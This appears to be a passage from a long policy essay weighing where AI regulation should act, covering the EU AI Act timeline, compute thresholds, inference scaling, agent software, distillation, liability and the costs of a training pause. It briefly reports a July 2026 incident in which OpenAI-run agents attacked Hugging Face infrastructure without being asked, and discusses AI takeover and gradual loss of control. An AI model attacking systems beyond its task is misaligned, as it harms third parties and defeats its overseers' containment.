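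| High-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. This is a weakness of regulating use. A compute threshold is a single number, but a standard for exam scoring would be little help in writing one for surgical robots.

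The newest ban covers both kinds of harm. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its text, which forbids companies to sell or use systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Nobody can tell from the image alone whether it is legal, because it can look the same with or without consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

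### The case for acting downstream

Some researchers think that most protection against misuse, not only against biased decisions, belongs downstream. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to prevent misuse.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful website. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. The harmful part is the website, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

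Disinformation is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could therefore use a model that never writes anything false to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context separately.

They conclude that the main defences should be where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of harmful websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Red teams should assume that people can misuse any model, and should find out which new attacks it makes possible so that potential victims can prepare. Anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should monitor for misuse and report it.

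Monitoring has one advantage over refusing requests, because an investigator can review an account's whole history instead of judging one request at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 belongs to a criminal, and an automatic filter catches every criminal but also flags one harmless account in 1,000. The filter would flag about 100 innocent customers for each criminal. Blocking every flagged account would be unfair, but an investigator could review their histories and perhaps connect one to a real attack.

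Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They accept child sexual abuse material as an exception, and they think studying the model makes sense when the problem is bad legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, so a general rule favoring either one is unhelpful.

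Their third example, biological weapons, partly supports Cullen. They argued that the information was already on the internet, that the hard parts were getting materials and handling them in a laboratory, and that a model could avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and were still useful for other subjects. Laboratory work remains an obstacle, though a smaller one if a model can guide a beginner through it.

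Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a more systematic case for downstream measures. They call rules about which models exist and who gets them *capability-modifying*, and contrast them with *adaptation*, which reduces the damage from models that people already have. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop the use from causing its first harm (defence), or limit the consequences (remedy). They apply this to three threats:

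| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked material in an election | Make election interference a crime | Help voters check where a video came from | Investigate openly; rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and repair flaws first | Keep backup power; practise restarting the grid |
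| Institutions hand over important decisions to AI | Limit automation until the systems have proved trustworthy | Require human oversight and audits | Remove harmful systems from their positions |

Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because controlling the models gets harder. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Capability controls also affect harmless uses. Blocking a model from discussing virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as terrorists. Even so, they want adaptation to complement controls on models, not replace them.

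The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, goes further in criticising attempts to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She responds to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed doing this by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that future AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks this policy would fail.

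Toner's argument starts from the same problem that weakens compute thresholds. A government can track the few developers at the frontier, but the compute needed for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Because soil naturally contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Controls on a fixed AI ability would also become more invasive and less effective.

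Toner suggests using the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. Governments could use it to help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer. She also thinks chip export controls are more realistic if their purpose is to limit how many actors can build frontier models.

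Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They argue that if restrictions can provide only a few months' delay, the urgent task is to prepare schools, hospitals and power grids, because that preparation will help wherever an attack comes from. Relying on restrictions alone would also be fragile, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could make them ineffective.

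This raises PauseAI's problem with numbers again, because thousands of hospitals, schools and local governments would have to improve their defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at coordinating that many actors. But a hospital that doesn't update its software mostly endangers itself and its patients, and the hospital next door can still be safe. The chance that *at least one* hospital fails is therefore the wrong measure for most cyberattacks, though it would matter for an engineered virus that spread from the first place it infected.

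### Too fast to adapt, or nobody to blame

The value of adaptation depends on how long it takes. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable software, and criminals get a model that can exploit it six months after the first frontier model could. The hospitals are then exposed for 18 months. Delaying wide access by another six months reduces this to 12, so upstream and release rules can make adaptation more effective even if the rules eventually fail. But it is hard to be confident that governments will use a few extra months well, since the EU has just postponed its rules for AI in hiring and credit by 16 months.

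Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may change faster than institutions can respond and that some damage may be permanent. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even after the evidence was widely understood. The delay did terrible harm, but societies survived it because smoking never threatened to kill everyone at once. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years. In a sudden global catastrophe, remedies come too late, so defences have to work the first time. PauseAI's preference for prevention is much more convincing for this kind of threat than for phishing.

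Much of the downstream argument also assumes that a person is misusing the AI. Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. In the July 2026 incident, nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so nobody would have broken a rule against dangerous instructions. A rule about containing agents could have applied to OpenAI, which was running them, but it would have worked only if the containment held.

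However, people could also lose control gradually, and rules on use are relevant to that. In Bernardi and colleagues' third example, companies, governments and armies each give AI more decisions because it seems to do better than people, until nobody can oversee the result. No one intends any harm, and each model may have passed its tests before release. A ban on training could prevent this only by stopping the development of models that are capable enough. A rule that reserves certain decisions for people would address it directly, as long as the people deciding still understand what they are approving.

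## Where the stages run into each other

PauseAI's ranking assumes that a model goes through the pipeline once, in one direction, with training deciding what the model can do and the later stages deciding only who gets it and what for. That was a fair description of most language models in 2023. Since then, developers and users have learned to add a good deal of ability after training, to train one model on another's answers, and to use finished models to help develop their successors. The size of a training run is now a much weaker guide to what a model will be able to do. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines ability "empirically false at the frontier", which goes too far if it means that training compute no longer matters.

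### More compute for each answer

*Inference scaling* means using more compute on a question after training is over, without changing the model's weights. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can try the problem many times while a program picks the best attempt. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the program can identify correct solutions, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing one, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to.

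DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero provides an unusually clear measurement of how much search during play improves a trained network. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the research group GovAI, compares the final network's ratings with and without search. The network was rated 3,055, a professional's level, when it chose each move directly, and 5,185 when it first searched through possible moves and replies. With that gap, the version without search could expect to win about one game in 200,000.

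Language models gain less, and the gains are uneven. Extra inference helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks where somebody can check the answer. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. An earlier version of his paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb:

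effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU and California would both treat it as a small model, although it would perform like a model above both their thresholds. In practice the gains often level off after inference has increased by a few factors of ten, but developers keep raising the point at which this happens. In December 2024 OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

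The boundary between training and use fails here. Ord wrote in the earlier version that training thresholds are meant "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If a model's ability depends on how much computing power a user puts into each answer, a regulator cannot tell from the model alone whether it is dangerous. This weakens rules at level 3 and makes rules for whoever runs the model more important. PauseAI's cap would also not freeze AI at its present level, because developers could keep improving the models they already had.

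Ord first thought inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. By October 2025 he had softened this to "complicate", because big models also benefit from extra inference. The most capable models will therefore probably still have the most training compute. He suggests that evaluators test models with a generous inference budget, which the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take into account. Lawmakers could also add a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them use a lot of inference, though this would make the rule much less simple. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that laws allow regulators to change the metric as well as the threshold.

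Some of the effects are good for safety. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of a new model, so the model would have less impact in its first weeks. Stolen weights would also be worth less to a thief who wants to run a business on them. But a thief who needs only a few very good answers, such as about biological weapons, would have more models to choose from.

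### Software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. A program turns the model into an agent by giving it a goal, then repeatedly asking it for the next action, carrying out that action with a browser or another tool, and feeding back the result until the task is finished. The program often saves notes so that the model can resume its work.

Such a program can make a model much more capable without any training. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete the whole task only 37% of the time. If the program can detect a failed step and let the model retry it once, the chance of failing a step drops to one in 10,000, and the model completes the task 99% of the time.

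The software around a model can also change how it behaves. In OpenAI's tests after the July 2026 incident, the same weights attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Evaluators who had tested only one of these set-ups would have learned little about the other.

The boundary between release and use breaks down for agent programs. A test before release covers a model together with particular software, but anyone with access to the model can write different software the next day. PauseAI puts programs like AutoGPT at level 1, as a matter for users. But someone who writes a better agent program is in effect doing part of the developer's work, after the only test that a release rule requires.

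### Fine-tuning by other firms

PauseAI treats fine-tuning as training and says a cap on training runs could include it. This makes sense technically, but it undermines the reason for ranking level 3 above level 1. A handful of companies train frontier models from scratch, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it. If level 3 covers everyone who fine-tunes, it no longer depends on a small group.

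Fine-tuning is also one of several ways to get a capable model without a large training run. Ansari cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos that also includes reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and scaling up inference. Fine-tuning, reusing parts, and enlarging a model all build on training that somebody else may have paid for and perhaps reported to a regulator. A threshold that counts only the new developer's compute would miss most of the compute used to produce the model.

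How many firms can do this depends on how the original developer released the model. A developer that keeps the weights can offer fine-tuning as a service, inspect the data and refuse requests, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights. Rules on release therefore partly determine how many actors rules on training must cover. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, would start with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developer rather than regulate downstream developers directly.

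### Distillation

With distillation, a company doesn't need the other model's weights. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having another OpenAI model translate them, and assembling 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reprinted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is using the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

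The training itself uses too little compute for any practical compute threshold to catch. If each example had 2,000 tokens and the model went through them three times, the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.45 × 10⁷), or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. PauseAI's limit is more than 300,000 times higher, and the 10²³ FLOP that the strictest treaty proposal would allow for further training of an existing model is more than 3,000 times higher.

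In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". It describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models and hide who sent them. China's foreign ministry told the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

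Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by an American think tank, lists the exchanges with Claude that the company attributes to four of the six:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
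| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP notes that these are the provider's allegations and cover different periods. They also leave out whatever the companies took from other American models.

It is much harder to say how much of China's progress this explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert used Anthropic's earlier figures to estimate that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve the later phases of training meaningfully. The open model Olmo 3, by comparison, used 20 billion tokens of such examples.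 Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

Lambert returned to the question in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written under the name natolambert. He argues that a frontier model's answers are useful for getting started in a new subject, but a lot of reinforcement learning has to follow, so distillation explains less of the final result than it used to. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls the effect "oversold" and predicts that Chinese laboratories would not suffer massively without distillation.

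The advisory has problems with its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect that model. These problems make the advisory weak support for the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI, though they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. Lambert's objections are also more specific than anything the agencies offer in reply. Comparisons of test scores can't settle the matter either because, as SCSP points out, they don't separate the effects of distillation from those of the Chinese companies' own engineering.

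Even if distillation explains only part of the progress, it reverses PauseAI's ranking of the stages in one respect. The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures control who uses a released model and how, which PauseAI considers the weakest place to act, but they also hinder a competitor's training by denying it data.

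Restrictions on distillation will not work very well. Lambert thinks stopping it is almost impossible when requests can come through so many accounts and resellers. Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and he reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

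The dispute also matters for a pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (LessWrong, 2026) ask how the gap between the two countries would change if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the US through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models, an American pause would slow China too, and a training rule would have effects outside its own jurisdiction. If the progress is mostly homegrown, the gap would close.

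### Models that build their successors

AlphaGo Zero's training is an early case of use turning into development. The network played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose better moves than it could find directly. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves, which made it stronger even without search. The search found still better moves with the improved network, and the cycle started again. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

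Ord calls this "iterated distillation and amplification" and thinks it might also work for language models, though no laboratory was known to have succeeded when he wrote in October 2025. He worries that a company could make its best model much more capable in this way without anyone outside knowing. He would like companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

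Laboratories already use models for research in a more ordinary way. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

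Choosing what to do next is arguably the harder part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Research as a whole may have sped up less than these figures suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. For example, if writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast. The other half of the job limits the overall speedup until AI can do that too.

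When developers use AI models to help build new ones, the pipeline becomes a loop, and "earlier" no longer has a fixed meaning. The draft SAFE AI Act would have the government test a model before its developer uses it internally. That test would come after one training run and before the next, so it would be late for the model being tested but early for any model it helps build. A cap on training runs would not end the loop, because developers could still use their existing models to look for better training methods, and every improvement would let them do more below the cap.

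### Liability, and firms at several stages

PauseAI recognises that one kind of rule, legal liability for developers, doesn't fit its levels. Liability takes effect after a model is in use, which suggests level 1, but the prospect of paying damages may also make a developer reconsider releasing the model or even training it.

Lawyers and economists instead sort such rules by whether they apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*), as a licence or a required test does, or afterwards (*ex post*). Curl and Rozenshtein say liability has elements of both, since it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent further harm. Shavell's points about what officials know and what offenders can pay apply here too. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, he added that liability costs less to run, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, but that some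 companies may never be sued. He concluded that combining liability with regulation is often best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train, and that releasing it would earn $3 billion but carry a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would expect to pay $5 billion, more than it would earn, so it would not release it. If it foresaw this, it would not train the model either. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose would expect to pay just $1 billion, so training and release would both remain profitable and liability would deter neither.

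The stage at which liability influences a developer therefore depends on what the developer knows and when. If the danger becomes clear only in tests after training, the threat of a lawsuit can still prevent the release, but the weights already exist and somebody could steal them. Curl and Rozenshtein add that remedies after the fact work poorly for fast or irreversible harm, which is the kind PauseAI worries about.

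A company can also be at several stages at once. If the agencies' account is right, Moonshot uses Claude (level 1), publishes its models' weights for others to build on (level 2), and develops models (level 3). MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for internal software development as well as for distillation. Ord thinks the secrecy around internal models strengthens the case for regulating developers as companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Under such a rule, regulators would not have to decide which stage a company is at.

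### What still needs chips

Defenders of early intervention can answer that almost all of these routes depend on hardware. More inference needs more chips. Lambert describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute", because the American provider's chips produce the answers. Reinforcement learning offers no such shortcut, because the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute. He therefore expects limits on chip sales to matter far more than limits on distillation.

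The same may hold for automated research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace. If AI can supply the labour, chips are the main thing left to control. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most compute.

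This reply supports the top of PauseAI's ranking better than its policy. It makes hardware more important and training thresholds less important, but PauseAI's central demand is a pause defined partly by a training threshold.

The reply also works much better for some routes than for others. A developer could train a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens using about 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so 10,000 attempts at a 1,000-token answer take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table compares the compute for these attempts with the distillation example and with xAI's Grok 4, which according to Ord used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP after pretraining. Its figures are again based on H100s running at 40% of full speed.

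| Activity | Hardware needed |
|---|---|
| One answer chosen from 10,000 attempts | 8 H100s for 9 minutes |
| Training a 72-billion-parameter model on 10,750 distilled examples | 8 H100s for 2.4 hours |
| A million answers a day, each chosen from 10,000 attempts | 52,000 H100s running continuously |
| Later training on the scale of Grok 4 | 29,000 H100s for 100 days |

Inspectors could probably find the sites in the last two rows if nobody tried to hide them. The uses in the first two rows need only a single server, which no inspectorate could track down. Hardware rules can therefore limit how widely people use a powerful model and how fast laboratories improve it, but they can do little about someone who already has the weights and wants one dangerous answer. Protection against that person has to come from rules that keep dangerous abilities out of the model or prevent people from obtaining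 it.

Even larger uses of inference may become harder to monitor. A training run works best in one big data centre, but a company can spread inference over many smaller sites and several providers. Ord expects this to make data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls less effective.

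## What early intervention costs

PauseAI ranks its four levels only by how much protection they give. A government choosing between rules also needs to know what else each rule would stop, who would gain power from it, and whether legislators would pass it and keep it. Upstream rules do worse on most of these criteria, although supporters have an answer to every objection.

### Blunt rules

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules generally become less precise the further upstream they apply. Chips are general-purpose, so a limit on them restricts good uses of AI along with bad ones. In their example, export controls on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development and surveillance. A company that offers a finished product can set much more precise rules. It can forbid customers to make political advertisements with its tools and still let them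 write about politics.

Medical researchers might lose more than the AI companies regulators are targeting, because a chip shortage raises prices. In a hypothetical example, a university laboratory with $3 million can buy 100 chips at $30,000 each, but only 75 at $40,000. A frontier company would keep buying at the higher price if it still earned more from each chip than it paid.

Rationing could prevent this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes production quotas for AI chips and limits on how many each buyer may have. It compares this to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate need. A chip authority could similarly reserve a share for hospitals and universities. But officials would then have to judge which uses are legitimate, and regulators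 usually have the knowledge to do that only at the deployment end of the pipeline.

Training rules are more selective than chip limits. PauseAI's ban would exempt narrow systems, and most specialised medical models are far too small to reach a compute threshold. The loss would be the general models that developers didn't train, some of which might have been very good at medicine.

How much the bluntness of upstream rules matters also depends on the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein think such rules suit harms that are recognisable without knowing the circumstances, though they consider these harms rare. Knowledge of virology, for example, can help somebody make either a weapon or a vaccine. But the harm from an AI escaping its developer's control depends little on what the developer wanted it for.

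### Acting before anyone knows enough

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, a government can still change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and the public depend on the technology, and changing course is expensive. The same dilemma recurs with every AI model. A regulator can easily stop a planned training run, but there is no model to test yet. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can test it, but the regulator can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

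Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same problem as a choice between preventing harm and responding to it. Prevention requires predictions, which are especially hard for a technology with so many uses, so preventive rules tend to cover too much. Responding lets a society learn from real harm, but the victims suffer that harm and may not be compensated. Some can't afford a lawyer, and others each lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even if the total damage is large. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention mainly for fast or irreversible harm.

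A small calculation shows how much the size of the harm matters. Suppose a restriction costs 10 and the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous (both numbers are invented). Acting now costs 10 for certain. A government that waits will impose the restriction only if the danger proves real, so the restriction costs 2 on average, but the government may find out too late. Let h be the chance that a real danger causes its harm before the government acts.

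- If the harm would be 50, waiting costs 2 + 10h on average and is the better choice unless h is above 80%.
- If the harm would be 1,000, waiting costs 2 + 200h and is the better choice only if h is below 4%.

PauseAI is thinking of harm much larger than 1,000 on this scale, so even a small chance of learning too late would justify acting early. The same reasoning does little to support early rules against biased hiring programs, since a government can later ban a program and compensate its victims.

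The calculation assumes, not quite rightly, that the government learns nothing if it acts early and that it can lift the restriction without difficulty. Researchers can learn a lot from existing models during a pause, though not everything they would learn from larger ones. A restriction can be hard to remove once an agency and some protected companies depend on it.

### More power in fewer hands

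Licensing lets officials decide which companies may develop advanced AI, and control over chips gives them power over every organisation that needs large amounts of computing. Curl and Rozenshtein note that restricting dangerous abilities often requires centralised power, and that AI policy experts disagree about whether centralising power makes AI safer. When there are many developers, one may notice a problem that another has missed, and a single failure does less damage. But competing developers may take less care over safety, and a regulator has more of them to watch.

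Some proposals would centralise much of the control over advanced AI. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a global cap on training compute and an international consortium for advanced AI, called MAGIC. The consortium is intended to make democratic oversight possible, but whether it did would depend on which governments ran it and what others could do if they ran it badly.

Enforcement would also require surveillance. Under the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, auditors would review how much compute a data centre used and who entered the building. Software would flag unusual activity, inspectors could arrive unannounced, and cloud providers would have to identify their large customers. Inspectors can count chip-hours without reading anyone's data, but data centres hold private messages and medical records as well as AI models, and a government with such a system might find other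 uses for it.

Large companies may benefit from rules that are supposed to restrain them. Suppose a licence costs $50 million in lawyers, tests and security. That is 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $100 million. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that concentrated industries gain enough lobbying power to capture their regulators. A government competing with China may also want to protect a few "national champions". In a small example of unequal access in 2026, large companies read the White House's testing framework while most open-source developers were still waiting to see it.

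Supporters of regulation can answer that AI is already concentrated in a few companies that voters did not choose and whose leaders they cannot remove. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia controls 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, and most developers use cloud infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Even Koonin, who opposes a comprehensive treaty, considers the concentration of frontier development in a few private companies a legitimate reason for public concern.

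This is a good answer to the claim that regulation would create concentration, but different upstream rules would affect concentration differently. A ban on all training runs above a certain size stops the richest developers from pulling further ahead, while a licence that only they can afford protects them from competitors. PauseAI puts both at level 3.

### Whether restraint would last

Koonin argues that states keep agreements while compliance requires little sacrifice and break them when the sacrifice grows. His main precedent is climate policy. After the agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, some governments withdrew, quietly revised their targets, or reported compliance while emissions kept rising. He expects the temptation to be stronger with AI, because a state that breaks an AI agreement could gain a military advantage as well as an economic one. The burden would also be uneven,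 because outsiders could check whether an open society complied but not whether an authoritarian state with secret laboratories did. The agreement might therefore restrain only the countries that honoured it.

The last step relies on Koonin's view that outsiders can't verify AI development, which is too pessimistic about the largest data centres. The climate comparison is also imperfect. A country that burns coal keeps most of the benefit and shares the damage with the rest of the world, but an AI that escapes control would threaten the country that built it as well. Suppose a government values the advantage from breaking an agreement at 10 and the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if the government thinks that doing so raises the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Koonin's prediction is therefore plausible for governments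 that consider the danger remote, but much less so for those that take it seriously.

Al Ramiah and colleagues point to more encouraging precedents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and inspectors found undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have ratified, has led states to destroy virtually all the stockpiles they declared. Koonin views the same record less favorably. The nuclear treaty slowed the spread of weapons but didn't prevent it, as North Korea shows, and members of the chemical convention have violated it repeatedly. A treaty with that record could still give safety researchers years more to work, but it would be inadequate if a single violation could be fatal.

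Koonin also doubts that any administration could indefinitely resist pressure at home for more capable AI. Giving up nuclear weapons had little effect on daily life in most countries, but giving up more capable AI could mean worse cancer diagnosis, slower drug development and smaller harvests. Oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers would all have reasons to object. Many Americans are already hostile to AI, but he thinks they mostly object to its energy needs and to how people use it, and would not support giving up the American lead.

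A treaty could offer something in return. Members of the nuclear treaty accept limits on weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI. A pause like the one PauseAI proposes would also let people keep the models they already use. But the benefits people forgo would probably grow each year, while the disaster the pause prevents would remain invisible. If the US and China each had an independent 10% chance per year of abandoning an agreement, the chance of both staying in it for ten years would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. *AI Policy Proposals*, an unsigned document that supports a ban on research into more capable AI, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to maintain a pause for more than a few years.

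Koonin warns that a laboratory might also respond to strict supervision by moving abroad, spreading its work across countries or publishing its weights. Curl and Rozenshtein add that restrictions on chips encourage buyers to find other suppliers or ways to use fewer chips. They suggest that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficient methods may have been an unintended result of American export controls. However, a frontier laboratory that moved would still need tens of thousands of chips, and a coalition that controlled the supply could refuse to provide them. Upstream rules are therefore less vulnerable to relocation than a national rule about training, provided that the coalition holds together.

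Koonin prefers narrow agreements where the harm is severe and the lost benefits are small. His examples are fully autonomous lethal weapons, AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. He models these agreements on the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But he reports that the historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the same institution, reached nearly the opposite conclusion and recommended a rapid détente with China based on AI arms control.

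### What accumulates during a pause

A pause on large training runs doesn't by itself stop chip production or research, so when it ends, developers may be able to train a far more capable model than any they had when it began. This unused potential is called an *overhang*. The sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, because nobody would have had intermediate models to study or time to adapt to them.

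The size of the jump depends on how the pause works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year chips allow the largest possible training run to triple in size, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given ability. If a three-year pause caps runs at the size of the largest so far, chips will allow a run 27 times as large when it ends. Methods will also be eight times as efficient, but developers can use them under the cap throughout the pause, so those gains arrive gradually and the jump at the end is 27-fold.

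If regulators instead lower the ceiling every year to cancel out the better methods, the pause is stricter, but the eightfold gain also accumulates, and the jump at the end is 27 × 8, or 216-fold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly to keep up with better methods. These revisions would make their pause more effective while it lasts, but also more dangerous if it ends abruptly.

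Their production quotas are a partial remedy. If these kept the world's chip capacity constant, the jump in the example would shrink from 216-fold to eightfold. PauseAI's proposal to limit the publication of new architectures is similarly meant to "prevent sudden capability jumps". The overhang argument therefore counts against pausing only training and in favour of intervening even further upstream, where the rules are blunter and, for algorithms, much harder to enforce.

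Regulators could also end the pause gradually, for example by tripling the ceiling three times, with several months of tests after each increase. This would spread out the 27-fold gain from chips. It works if the pause ends as planned, but if the pause ends because a government withdraws, there may be no such steps.

Even without a pause, developers in the example would reach the 216-fold level within the same three years. A pause delays that level, though it may make its arrival more sudden. It might also reduce investment in chips, since companies would need fewer for training, though many would still buy chips to run existing models. The overhang is a serious problem mainly if people would have used gradual progress to improve safety and they make poor use of the extra years.

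### Strong rules that may never pass

PauseAI compares rules as if they were already in force. A campaigner or legislator has to consider the chance of getting there:

expected protection = strength × chance of adoption × compliance

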